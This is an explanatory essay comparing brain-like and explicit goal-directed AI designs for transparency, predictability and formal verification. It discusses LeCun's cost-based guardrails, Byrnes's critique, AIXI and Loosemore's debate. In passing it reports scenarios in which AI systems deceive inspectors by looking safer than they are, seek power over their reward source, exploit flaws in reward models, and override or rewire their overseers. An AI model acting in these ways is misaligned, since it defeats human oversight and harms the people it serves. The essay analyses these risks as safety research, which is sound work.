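# Brain-like and goal-directed AI designs: which can be understood, predicted and verified?

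## The two kinds of design, and what it means to understand, predict or verify one

An AI system can store a goal and calculate which action would best achieve it, or it can have a structure and way of learning modeled on a brain's. AI safety researchers disagree about which design people could better understand, predict and verify. They disagree partly about facts and partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Brain-like" covers machines that have very little in common, and a person can understand a machine in one sense but not in another.

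### Systems that store a goal

An explicit goal-directed system has three parts. The world model represents the system's surroundings. Given a situation and a possible action, it returns the possible results and their probabilities. The utility function gives each result a number, which is higher for results the system prefers. The planner runs possible actions through the world model, collects the utility function's numbers for the results, and uses them to pick an action.

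The usual rule for picking comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it as a slogan: "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The expected utility of an action A is an average over its possible outcomes, in which each outcome o counts in proportion to its probability if the system takes A:

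EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a hospital. It can take the busy main corridor, take the longer back corridor, or wait for the main corridor to clear. The parcel may arrive on time (utility 10), arrive late (4) or get damaged (−20). The world model supplies the probabilities in the table.

| Action | On time (10) | Late (4) | Damaged (−20) | Expected utility |
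| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main corridor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Back corridor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.6 |

For the main corridor, the sum is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6.4. The back corridor scores highest, so the robot takes it.

If the utility of damage is raised from −20 to −5, damage is still the worst outcome and punctual delivery still the best, but the main corridor now scores 7.9 and the robot takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. With one set of utilities, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it at home scores 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, leaving it scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. Predicting what such a system will do therefore requires knowing the gaps between its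 utilities and the probabilities it assigns, as well as which outcomes it ranks best and worst. If the robot's world model put the risk of damage in the main corridor at 2 percent instead of 10, and added the other 8 percentage points to the chance of on-time delivery, the robot would take that corridor even with damage at −20.

Philosophers dispute whether the rule holds in some cases. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to given ends, and lists four challenges to it: infinite values, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. An engineer who writes a utility function has to take a position on these problems, and ignoring them is one way of doing so.

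Real planners mostly choose sequences of actions. Three options at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences, and the count triples with every further step, so a planner has to skip most of them. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned this way. It used the rules of chess as an exact world model, searched very quickly through possible moves, and used a formula to score the positions it might reach.

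Engineers can also replace one part without changing the others. *AEROS* (2026), which describes a software architecture for robots, treats the planner as a replaceable component. The tested version follows written rules and always produces the same plan for the same state of the world. A language model could serve as the planner instead, but the developers didn't test one because its output varies with the wording of the prompt, the model version and a setting that controls randomness, which would have added noise to their measurements.

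### The brain-like family

Neuroscientists often sort descriptions of the brain into three levels proposed by David Marr. The computational level covers what problem the brain solves, the algorithmic level covers what procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers how cells carry out that procedure. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses these levels to sort proposals for making AI safer with the help of neuroscience, and the proposals rely on very different levels. Brain-like designs in general vary in much the same way.

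Cognitive architectures copy the brain at the highest level, if they copy it at all. ACT-R and Soar, two long-running examples from psychology and computer science, are fixed frameworks of memories and decision rules that their designers meant to reproduce human thinking. In ACT-R, if-then rules compete to match the contents of a few small memory stores, and one rule fires at a time. A person can read the rules directly. The model need not contain neurons to resemble a brain in its division of labour and in the timing and errors it reproduces.

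Yu, Wei and colleagues (2024) use the label more loosely. In *Brain-inspired AI Agent*, they propose an agent whose modules correspond to regions of the human cortex. A model that handles images and text stands in for the primary visual cortex, and a large language model for part of the prefrontal cortex. The connections between the modules are modeled on the brain, but the modules themselves are ordinary commercial-style networks, and someone who wanted to know why the agent did something would have to look inside them.

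Spiking neural networks imitate the brain at a lower level, that of individual neurons. Units in a conventional artificial network pass on a number at every step. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a spiking neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold and only then sends a pulse. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, the stored charge also drains away. Suppose a unit loses a tenth of its charge at each step, receives 3 units of input per step and fires at 8. Its charge goes 3, 5.7, 8.13, and on the third step it fires and resets. With an input of 0.7 per step, the charge levels off at 7 and the unit never fires. Because charge drains away, the network's state depends on when its inputs arrived as well as how large they were.

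Neuromorphic AI is a looser category that can include spiking networks. The term here means AI that borrows elements of the brain's design without reproducing any particular brain. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, a reference page on a forum where much of this debate takes place, sets the bar higher, at copying most of the functionality of the human brain. It adds that the builders need not understand the inner workings any further than simulation requires. (Hardware engineers also use "neuromorphic" for chips that run spiking networks, which is a claim about the chip and says little about what the software on it does.)

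The version that matters most to the safety debate copies the brain's way of learning, rather than its regions or pulses. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and adjusts itself according to a reward signal. In model-based reinforcement learning, it also builds a world model and uses it to weigh actions before taking them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, thinks the human brain does something like this and that future AI may too. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes his account of the brain, which divides it into two parts.

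The learning part consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth, but over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by evolution. It runs innate reflexes and sends the reward and other training signals that determine what the learning part learns. On this account, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a human learns social deception because their steering parts reward different things, even though their learning parts have much the same structure.

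A person feels shame after a blunder in front of an admired colleague, yet nothing in the brainstem represents "colleague". To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains a large set of predictors, called Thought Assessors, which learn to forecast the steering part's signals from whatever thoughts are active. A predictor for laughter might begin by responding to tickling and peekaboo and end up responding to jokes. The fixed circuits can then use these forecasts. The essay in Asterisk cites supporting evidence, including songbirds whose dopamine neurons fire when a note comes closer to the song they have memorised, but says the theory is far from validated in its details. In a machine built this way, a person writes the reward rules and can read them, but the learning part fills up with concepts that nobody wrote. Byrnes bases a separate argument on this gap.

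Brain emulation, which aims to reproduce one particular brain, is at the far end of the range. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces the same outputs by implementing the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

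Nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on this goal. Brain maps are improving, though. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. Enthusiasts soon had simulations based on the map playing video games, and Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons, but not how strong they are, how long signals take to cross them or how each cell behaves electrically.

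### Designs that belong to both families

A brain-like learner can have an explicit reward function, and a planner can contain learned networks. Like earlier game-playing programs, DeepMind's AlphaZero searches ahead through possible moves, but it replaces their hand-written scoring formula with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. ACT-R, a brain-like design, keeps its current goal in a separate memory store, where a programmer can look it up.

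The clearest hybrid is the architecture that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes its modules. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts where they would lead, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The system acts to keep its expected future cost low, which is the expected-utility rule with the sign reversed. It resembles the hospital robot in these respects, but its world model is a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, much as LeCun thinks babies learn by watching. The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and stands for basic needs such as pain, pleasure and hunger. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost and reflects the influence of culture and other people.

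The goal of this machine is only partly explicit. Anyone can read the intrinsic cost, but when the machine chooses between two long plans, the scores it compares may come largely from the critic, which is a learned network. A reward function scores a learner's behaviour while it learns, and the goal the learner acquires need not match it, whereas a utility function is used to evaluate options when the machine chooses. LeCun's intrinsic cost partly serves both purposes, so it is not a full statement of what the machine will pursue.

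### Where language-model agents fit

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are agents that run on large language models, and they don't fit well into either family. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then gets further training, some of it by reinforcement learning. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls such a model, carries out the actions it outputs (running code, searching, sending a message) and feeds back the results. The underlying architecture, the transformer, owes little to the brain, according to Asterisk, and developers do not train it the way Byrnes thinks brains learn. The model's stored knowledge also stays fixed after training, while a brain keeps learning.

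A language-model agent also has no utility function in the sense above. It receives its task as sentences. Its training involved reward functions, but the agent does not use them when it runs, and no line of code or block of memory assigns numbers to outcomes. It can plan, and often does so in writing. Nobody put a goal into the network by hand, so experiments are needed to find out whether something inside it plays that role.

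Researchers keep adding the missing parts as separate components. In *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, a 2025 design for game characters, ordinary code lists the goals available at each moment, such as putting out a particular fire. The language model picks one, and a classical planning program works out the steps. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) gives an agent a separate world model, so it can simulate a series of tool calls and revise its plan before it makes any real calls. Either a language model or a fixed selection algorithm can make the final choice among the simulated plans.

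*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) goes furthest. Its agents play puzzle games whose rules they have to discover. Their instructions require them to write the world model as a program, write a planner that searches it, and act through that planner, without planning in any other way. If an agent patches the program's picture of the game to match the screen, it must treat the patch as temporary and as evidence that the world model still lacks some real mechanism.

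These hybrids make part of the process readable. A person can open the agent's file and read its assumptions about the game, which nobody can do with the network's weights. But the language model still wrote the file. In the firefighting example from *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025), a language model chose the goal, so the most important decision was left to the part that is hardest to read.

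### Transparency, predictability and formal verification

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet approvals of black applicants have been falling. When independent judges rate ten applicants as equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

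If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. With a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, an auditor may be able to follow the branches and find that it uses addresses to mark down people who were born in, or used to live in, mostly poor areas. Transparency is how far a person can inspect a system and say why it acts as it does. The applicant needs it to make a case, and an honest bank needs it to find the fault.

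Predictability, by contrast, is how accurately an observer can say beforehand what a system will do or what will result. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate its value with legal precedent. Judges follow precedent even where a fresh ruling might be better, because people can only write contracts if they know how a court will treat them. Someone saving for a house likewise benefits from knowing how the bank's algorithm will treat an application next year.

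The opaque version of the bank's algorithm may be quite predictable. After enough test applications, a clerk could forecast most rejections without knowing why they happened. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, could explain any part of the code they had written but could not say what move the machine would make next. There are far too many chess positions for them to have written in a good move for each one, and a machine that only repeated their own judgement would have played no better than they did.

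Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. The statement of that property is called the specification. (Mineault and colleagues use "specification" more broadly, for the whole problem of getting an AI to do what people mean instead of what they literally say.) The bank's defence is in effect an informal proof that is easy to make rigorous. The specification could be that any two applications that differ only in the applicant's race receive the same decision. An algorithm that never receives the race entry satisfies this, whatever else it does.

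Suppose the program rejects everyone born in one poor district and accepts everyone else, and that half of the black applicants and a tenth of the white applicants were born there. It then approves 50 percent of black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants. The proof is still correct, but the court cares about a different property, which depends on facts about the applicants that are not in the code. The bank needed a better specification, and better methods of proof would not have helped.

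Predicting what a machine will do can mean predicting its actions or predicting their outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would lead towards a win. A simple machine can present the opposite problem. The rule-based planner in *AEROS* always gives the same plan for the same state of the world, so an observer with a copy of the rules can predict what the robot will attempt next. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on the floor, the object and the people nearby, and the robot has to plan again after each step because the world has changed. When somebody calls a design predictable, it helps to ask which kind of prediction they mean. A hospital that lets a robot move among patients, for example, will want to know what route it will take as well as whether it will complete the delivery.

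The difference matters little for a chess program, since every legal move is safe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it becomes serious for a machine that acts across many fields, in situations its designers never pictured. Nobody can write down the safe behaviour for each situation in advance, so checking the system's safety would mean establishing what it is trying to do. An inspector would know which lines of Deep Blue's code to read for this, but in a large language model the equivalent part may not exist, or may take years of research to find.

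## The case for explicit goals and designs built from first principles

Inspectors are more likely to identify a machine's goals if its builders knew what they were making. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this idea to compare several routes to human-level AI and preferred a mathematical design to a brain-inspired one.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues that people who design an AI from first principles probably have to understand it better than people who imitate the brain. A top-down project takes little or nothing from biology. Its builders have no working example to copy, so if they misunderstand a step, the machine will probably fail. A neuromorphic project can borrow from the brain, which scientists already know is a neural network that uses reinforcement learning and handles perception in a hierarchy. Bostrom thinks that with a few more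 principles of this kind, somebody might build a working machine without fully understanding why it works. He compares the two projects to a student who works out the answers in an exam and one who copies them from a classmate.

Bostrom thinks this understanding matters because he would like the builders of the first human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about how it will behave as its intelligence grows. Testing can't fully replace such proofs, because a test only shows what the system does at its present level of ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of intelligent agents, added in 2014 that a capable system that models its programmers might act to look safer than it is, because passing inspection serves its goal. A theorem can cover situations that nobody has tested, but proving one requires a precise description of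 the system.

Neuromorphic AI is the less desirable path if top-down work forces builders to understand their machine, copying the brain does not, and theorems depend on that understanding. Bostrom objects on the same grounds to brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection and can make up for a lack of insight with enough hardware. He also expects that attempts at brain emulation would lead to neuromorphic AI before they succeeded. Some people favour emulations because their behaviour would be more familiar. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, replies that engineers can design an AI to be understood, and that people have less idea how a modified emulation would behave.

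Bostrom's article supports the first step only with the exam analogy, and he presents that step as merely likely. Avoiding biology doesn't guarantee understanding. MIRI complained that AI researchers often try a technique ad hoc and adopt it because it works on some set of problems. Large language models, a later example, owe little to the brain, yet their developers still can't explain most of what happens inside them. In Bostrom's scheme they are closest to brute force.

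### Why separate parts should help

MIRI hoped that mathematical models of ideal reasoning and choice would let engineers build an agent from components that people can inspect and verify. The hospital robot has a separate utility function, world model and planner, so engineers can check each one on its own. One engineer can read the utilities and object, before the robot has moved, that −20 is too mild a penalty for a damaged parcel. Another can switch off the planner and compare the world model's forecasts with a month of corridor records. A third can test the planner on small problems whose best answers she has worked out by hand. If the world model is poor, the team can replace it and keep the rest. In a language model, knowledge, planning habits and whatever serves as a goal share the same weights, so retraining to correct one may change the others.

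Engineers can also hold different parts of a system to different standards. MIRI suggested that people might accept occasional errors in an AI's object recognition or speech, but would want much stronger assurance about its core decision-making, especially about any module that approves changes to the AI itself.

Guarantees about the robot's parts can sometimes be combined into a guarantee about the whole, without analysing the whole robot at once. Suppose the engineers could show that, for every action, the probability the robot gives to any outcome or group of outcomes is within 5 percentage points of the true one. The utilities run from −20 to 10, a range of 30, so the expected utility the robot calculates for an action is wrong by at most 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. If the planner always picks the action with the highest calculated expected utility, its choice is at most 3 points worse than the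 best available action, because the chosen action's figure may be 1.5 too high and the best action's 1.5 too low.

The guarantee is weak, though. The back corridor scored only 1.2 points higher than the main corridor, so errors of this size could reverse the choice. Errors can also accumulate over a sequence of actions, so after ten steps the limit may be ten times looser, at 30 points, which is the entire gap between the best and worst outcomes.

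The condition "for every action" is also hard to meet. Corridor records show how accurate the world model is about trips that robots have made. The planner considers untried actions too, and because it picks the highest score, it tends to pick actions whose results the model overrates. (Researchers on guaranteed safe AI, a programme for attaching proofs to AI systems, have to deal with this problem.)

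### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, calls his version of this approach "objective-driven AI". The slides for a lecture he gave in April 2026, LeCun's *World Models* (2026), divide the cost of a plan into two kinds. If the world model predicts that a plan would lead through the states s₁ to sₙ, the total cost is:

C = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

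The task cost T measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail cost G applies at every step and is high when the predicted state is dangerous.

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) explains how the machine would search for the plan with the lowest total cost. All the modules are differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost. The planner adjusts every action slightly to lower the cost, then repeats the calculation. The machine carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have used a similar procedure since the 1950s.

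Suppose the hospital robot's task cost is the number of metres left to the ward, and it incurs a guardrail cost of 50 whenever it comes within half a metre of a person. Pushing through a crowd would get it to the door with one close pass, at a cost of 50. Waiting by the wall would leave it 8 metres short, at a cost of 8, so the robot waits, even though nobody trained it for that particular corridor. LeCun contrasts this with language models. In a Paris talk transcribed in the blog post *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe "by design" and not through fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to shape a language model's behaviour.

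A guardrail written as a cost can be outweighed by other costs. If an engineer who wanted faster deliveries raised the task cost to 10 per metre, waiting would cost 80 and the robot would push through. A strict constraint would prevent this by removing every plan with a close pass, however late the parcel. LeCun's slides show guardrails as costs, but he often describes them as constraints. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes his reply to fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who would rather have advanced AI predict the world than pursue goals. LeCun wrote that AI systems should instead have goals and be built so that they can do nothing except fulfil those goals within the guardrails.

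Both kinds of guardrail apply to predicted states. If the world model wrongly predicts that a patient will step aside, the predicted states won't include the robot passing close to the patient, so neither guardrail will keep the robot from moving forward.

LeCun's world models are trained networks. V-JEPA 2, one that his slides present, learned from a million hours of video and a million images. He wants such models to predict in an abstract space that leaves out unpredictable detail, rather than generate video. This makes technical sense because nobody can forecast every pixel, but an engineer can't watch the model's forecast as a film and first has to work out what its numbers represent. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview about the use of AI in science, LeCun said that trained predictive models can be accurate and fast but are "not necessarily models that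 explain anything".

LeCun's 2022 paper allows even the hard-wired part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, to be modulated by the configurator, a module that sets up the others for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to build and train the configurator among the open problems.

### What to write in the cost module

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of the brain resembles LeCun's architecture in several ways, thinks LeCun's proposal leaves out the hardest part. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) points out that LeCun lists possible ingredients of the intrinsic cost, such as curiosity and pleasure at the joy of nearby humans, but doesn't explain how to program them.

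Byrnes therefore guesses at a method in which people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is joyful, praising the robot or in pain. Engineers then train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. If the machine strapped people into beds and kept them on morphine and heroin until, in their delirium, they thanked it constantly, the frozen network might give the scene a nearly perfect score.

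Byrnes grants that the machine might not do this, but he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't, and he thinks the search makes such failures more likely. A network that scores ordinary scenes accurately will still score some strange ones wrongly. A planner that searches a huge range of plans for the one with the lowest cost is likely to find those errors, both in the frozen network and in the critic that estimates future costs.

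LeCun has since named two essential guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple, low-level rules, in a post reported by TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* (2025). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* (2025) quotes one of the simple rules, "Don't run people over". This rule is much easier to specify than empathy, but a robot still needs to recognise people to follow it. In practice the recogniser would be another trained network, and the planner could find its mistakes. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture to address the problems Byrnes raised.

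LeCun regards all this as ordinary engineering, and in 2025 he compared it to making aircraft safe, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he called such incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what people asked, inside badly designed sandboxes, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). But if agents can cause harm by doing what people ask, so could the machine LeCun proposes, which can only fulfil its given objectives, unless its guardrails succeed where the sandboxes failed.

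### AIXI, a fully specified agent

Bostrom's article itself contains a warning against treating a clear design as a safe one. AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, and a single line of mathematics defines it completely. It tries to maximise its total reward in an unknown environment.

AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with its observations. For each possible action, it then takes the weighted average of future reward over the remaining programs, assuming it will also choose the best actions later.

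Suppose that only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, which gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An action that earns 5 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one has an expected reward of 4. A second action earns 3 under both, so AIXI chooses the first.

The full version of AIXI involves infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry out the calculation. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", though programmers have built rough approximations.

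Bostrom wrote that, as best anyone can tell, AIXI "would destroy the world" if somebody had the physically impossible amount of computing power needed to run it. One reason, according to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that the drive to maximise reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. An agent that controls the source of its rewards can collect more than one that has to wait for people to provide them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the leading defences of the general form of this argument fail to establish what they need to.

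Bostrom discusses AIXI under the heading of brute force, but the subtitle of Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes it as "a mathematical top-down approach". Both descriptions are fair, because running AIXI would take impossible amounts of computation and defining it took mathematical insight. If Bostrom is right about AIXI, the path he prefers has already produced an agent that people understand very well but should never run. His argument is a reason to expect builders to understand what they make, but they still have to choose a safe goal.

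A defender of explicit designs can answer that researchers discovered the danger from AIXI's definition, without having to build it, and that they can change the definition and prove things about the result. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) does this. It scales up the agent's rewards so that they are near the top of the range the agent considers possible. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, an unfamiliar situation seems not worth the risk, because its rewards could be low. The agent also hands control to a safe mentor from time to time. The paper proves that the agent's rewards fall only slightly short of what it would get by following the best mentor, even though it calls on mentors less and less often.

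Nobody can change a large language model by rewriting one line and then prove what the change will do. But the theorem assumes that the mentors are safe, and its agent is a variant of AIXI, so the theorem offers little direct assurance about any machine people could build.

### The gap in ability

AIXI has the highest possible score on a formal measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. No working system derived from first principles has matched the general ability of today's trained networks. In his own slides, LeCun credits current AI with writing code, passing the bar exam and winning at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

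LeCun's alternative is still at an early stage. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from his own circle showed that current world models are brittle. In the April lecture, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

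LeCun replies that the comparison looks different in the physical world. A ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher without practice, and current robots come nowhere close. He blames this on building systems that act without predicting the consequences, an approach he thinks might also be dangerous. But he overstates the contrast in his slides, which describe language-model agents as having no reasoning and no way to imagine the effects of actions, because many of these agents write out plans before they act. In the interview with Manyika, he acknowledged that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose among them, which he called a very primitive kind of search.

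The gap doesn't undermine part of Bostrom's argument, because he ranked the paths by desirability and said nobody knew which would succeed first. Builders who want a competitive machine still have to deal with the gap, and LeCun does so by relying on trained networks for much of the machine. Engineers could read the search procedure, but they would have to study a neural network to check the robot's forecast of a crowded corridor.

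## The case for designs modelled on the brain

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought the danger in a goal-directed machine came from its explicit goal, the part people can read. In 2014 he argued that the best-known stories of AI catastrophe all assume such a goal, and that a design closer to the human mind wouldn't fail in the way they describe. Other supporters of brain-like designs rely more on familiarity. People have long studied minds like their own, and some of that knowledge might apply to a sufficiently similar machine.

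### Motives without a single point of failure

In one of the stories, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that people find this plausible because they have in mind a particular class of designs, which he calls Canonical Logical AI.

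A machine of this class stores knowledge as symbols, which it combines through logic into statements that each have some degree of truth. The core stays readable as long as no symbol contains machinery of its own that makes combinations of symbols behave unpredictably, and each symbol stands for something identifiable in the world. The machine may still use a neural network for a secondary task such as vision. A motivation system holds the goals as statements, breaks them into subgoals and aims for the highest expected utility.

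Loosemore's alternative is Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in which large numbers of units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A weak constraint is a preference that other preferences can outweigh. Suppose a smudged letter could be an H or an A. A reader takes it for an H between T and E, and for an A between C and T, because the neighbouring letters and the reader's knowledge of words together favour that reading, though no single rule decides it.

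| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic elements | Symbols with clear meanings | Units that may mean nothing on their own |
| Inside each element | No active machinery | Active machinery that affects how groups of units behave |
| Reaching a conclusion | Rules that preserve truth | Many units settling at once |
| Motivation | Stated goals and a utility calculation | Constraints spread through the network |

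Loosemore expects the machine's motives to work in the same way as its thinking. It would have a great many small links between kindness and concepts such as consent, distress and deception, rather than one formula for kindness, so an error in one link would matter little. He contrasts this with the "single-point-of-failure encoding" of goals in a logical AI. The hospital robot with a utility function had this weakness, since changing one number, the penalty for a damaged parcel, sent it down a different corridor.

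A network of five units shows what he means. Each unit is either up (+1) or down (−1). Every pair of units shares a link of weight 1, which pulls the two towards agreement, and each unit has a bias of 0.5 towards being up. The units update one at a time. A unit goes up if its input is positive and down if its input is negative:

input = (sum of the other four units' values) + 0.5

Suppose the hospital robot is deciding whether to push through a crowd, and the units stand for five judgements about the plan: it would frighten someone, it could knock someone over, the patients would object, the nurses would object, and it involves force. A unit that is up means yes. The biases represent weak evidence from the robot's sensors that each judgement is true. If all five units are up, the robot drops the plan.

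The network's behaviour supports Loosemore's view. In the all-up state, each unit receives 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and stays up. If an engineer accidentally deletes the link between "frighten" and "force", those two units each receive 3.5 and still stay up. They stay up even if the engineer reverses the link, so that it pushes the two units toward opposite states, because each still receives 2.5. The network can also repair mistakes. If two of the five units start out down, each of those two receives 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 and goes up.

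But the all-down state is stable too. Each unit in it receives −4 + 0.5 = −3.5 and stays down, although all the evidence favours being up. In this state, the robot would push through the crowd. The network ends up there if it starts with one unit up or none. If it starts with two up, the result depends on which unit updates first. Deleting a link wouldn't help, because the two units it joined would still receive −2.5.

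All-up is the better answer by the network's own score, which adds the agreement between the ten pairs of units to the pull of the biases. All-up scores 12.5 and all-down scores 7.5. But a network in the all-down state can't reach all-up, because flipping a first unit would lower the score to 0.5, and the updating rule never makes a change that lowers the score. Designers can add random noise to move a network out of a poor state, but then they have to show that it escapes often enough. A motive spread over many links is hard to dislodge, even if it is the wrong one.

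### The dispute over infallibility

Loosemore also argued that the machines in the catastrophe stories are incoherent. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities are inexact and it has to cut searches short. Yet the machine in the dopamine story carries on after its programmers tell it that the plan is a mistake, so it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

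In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay from 2015, Loosemore adds that a machine that ignored such evidence once would probably have done so throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. He predicts that a logical AI that helped redesign itself would recommend switching to swarm relaxation.

Critics on LessWrong saw no contradiction. One argued that if programmers defined benevolence by some formula, B001, the machine might understand perfectly well that people mean something else by the word and still maximise B001, because it is programmed to. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the standard argument, which he said his essay had already refuted.

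The critics have the stronger argument. In the formula for expected utility, a protest from the programmers is evidence about the world, so it can change the probabilities but not the utility function, which isn't a belief and can't be false. A machine can therefore doubt all its conclusions about how to achieve a goal without doubting the goal. Loosemore, in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, says that Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he was attacking, readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs they had been discussing. If so, Omohundro agreed about what such machines would be like, but that doesn't show they are impossible.

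Designers can build uncertainty about goals into an AI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, describes "value learners", which start with a range of possible utility functions, give each a probability and look for the one that best matches human preferences. For such a machine, a protest counts as evidence about the goal. This is still an explicit goal-directed design, so someone who shares Loosemore's worry about infallibility doesn't have to copy the brain.

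The two sides also disagreed about how much a fix for one scenario proves. In one version of the catastrophe, the programmers require the machine to check its plans with them, and it rewires their brains so that they approve. Loosemore asked why it didn't check with them before the rewiring, and said that giving efficiency a lower priority would solve the problem. A critic replied that the scenarios are only illustrations, and that engineers can probably guard against any particular failure but can't find all the failures by thinking up exotic disasters. Loosemore thought it would be a bait-and-switch to reject a fix because programmers might not adopt it. That is fair, but it doesn't address the critic's complaint, which was about failures nobody has thought of.

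The discussion was more productive when it turned to weak constraints. A critic worried that an AI's distinction between offering people a choice and forcing them might match the human one in most cases but differ in a few important ones. For example, the AI might not count psychological manipulation as force, because manipulation can consist entirely of text. Loosemore replied that a swarm system would classify manipulation as force without anyone listing it, because manipulation is linked to deception, deception to harm, and so on. He expected different systems of this kind to converge on much the same concepts, including human ones.

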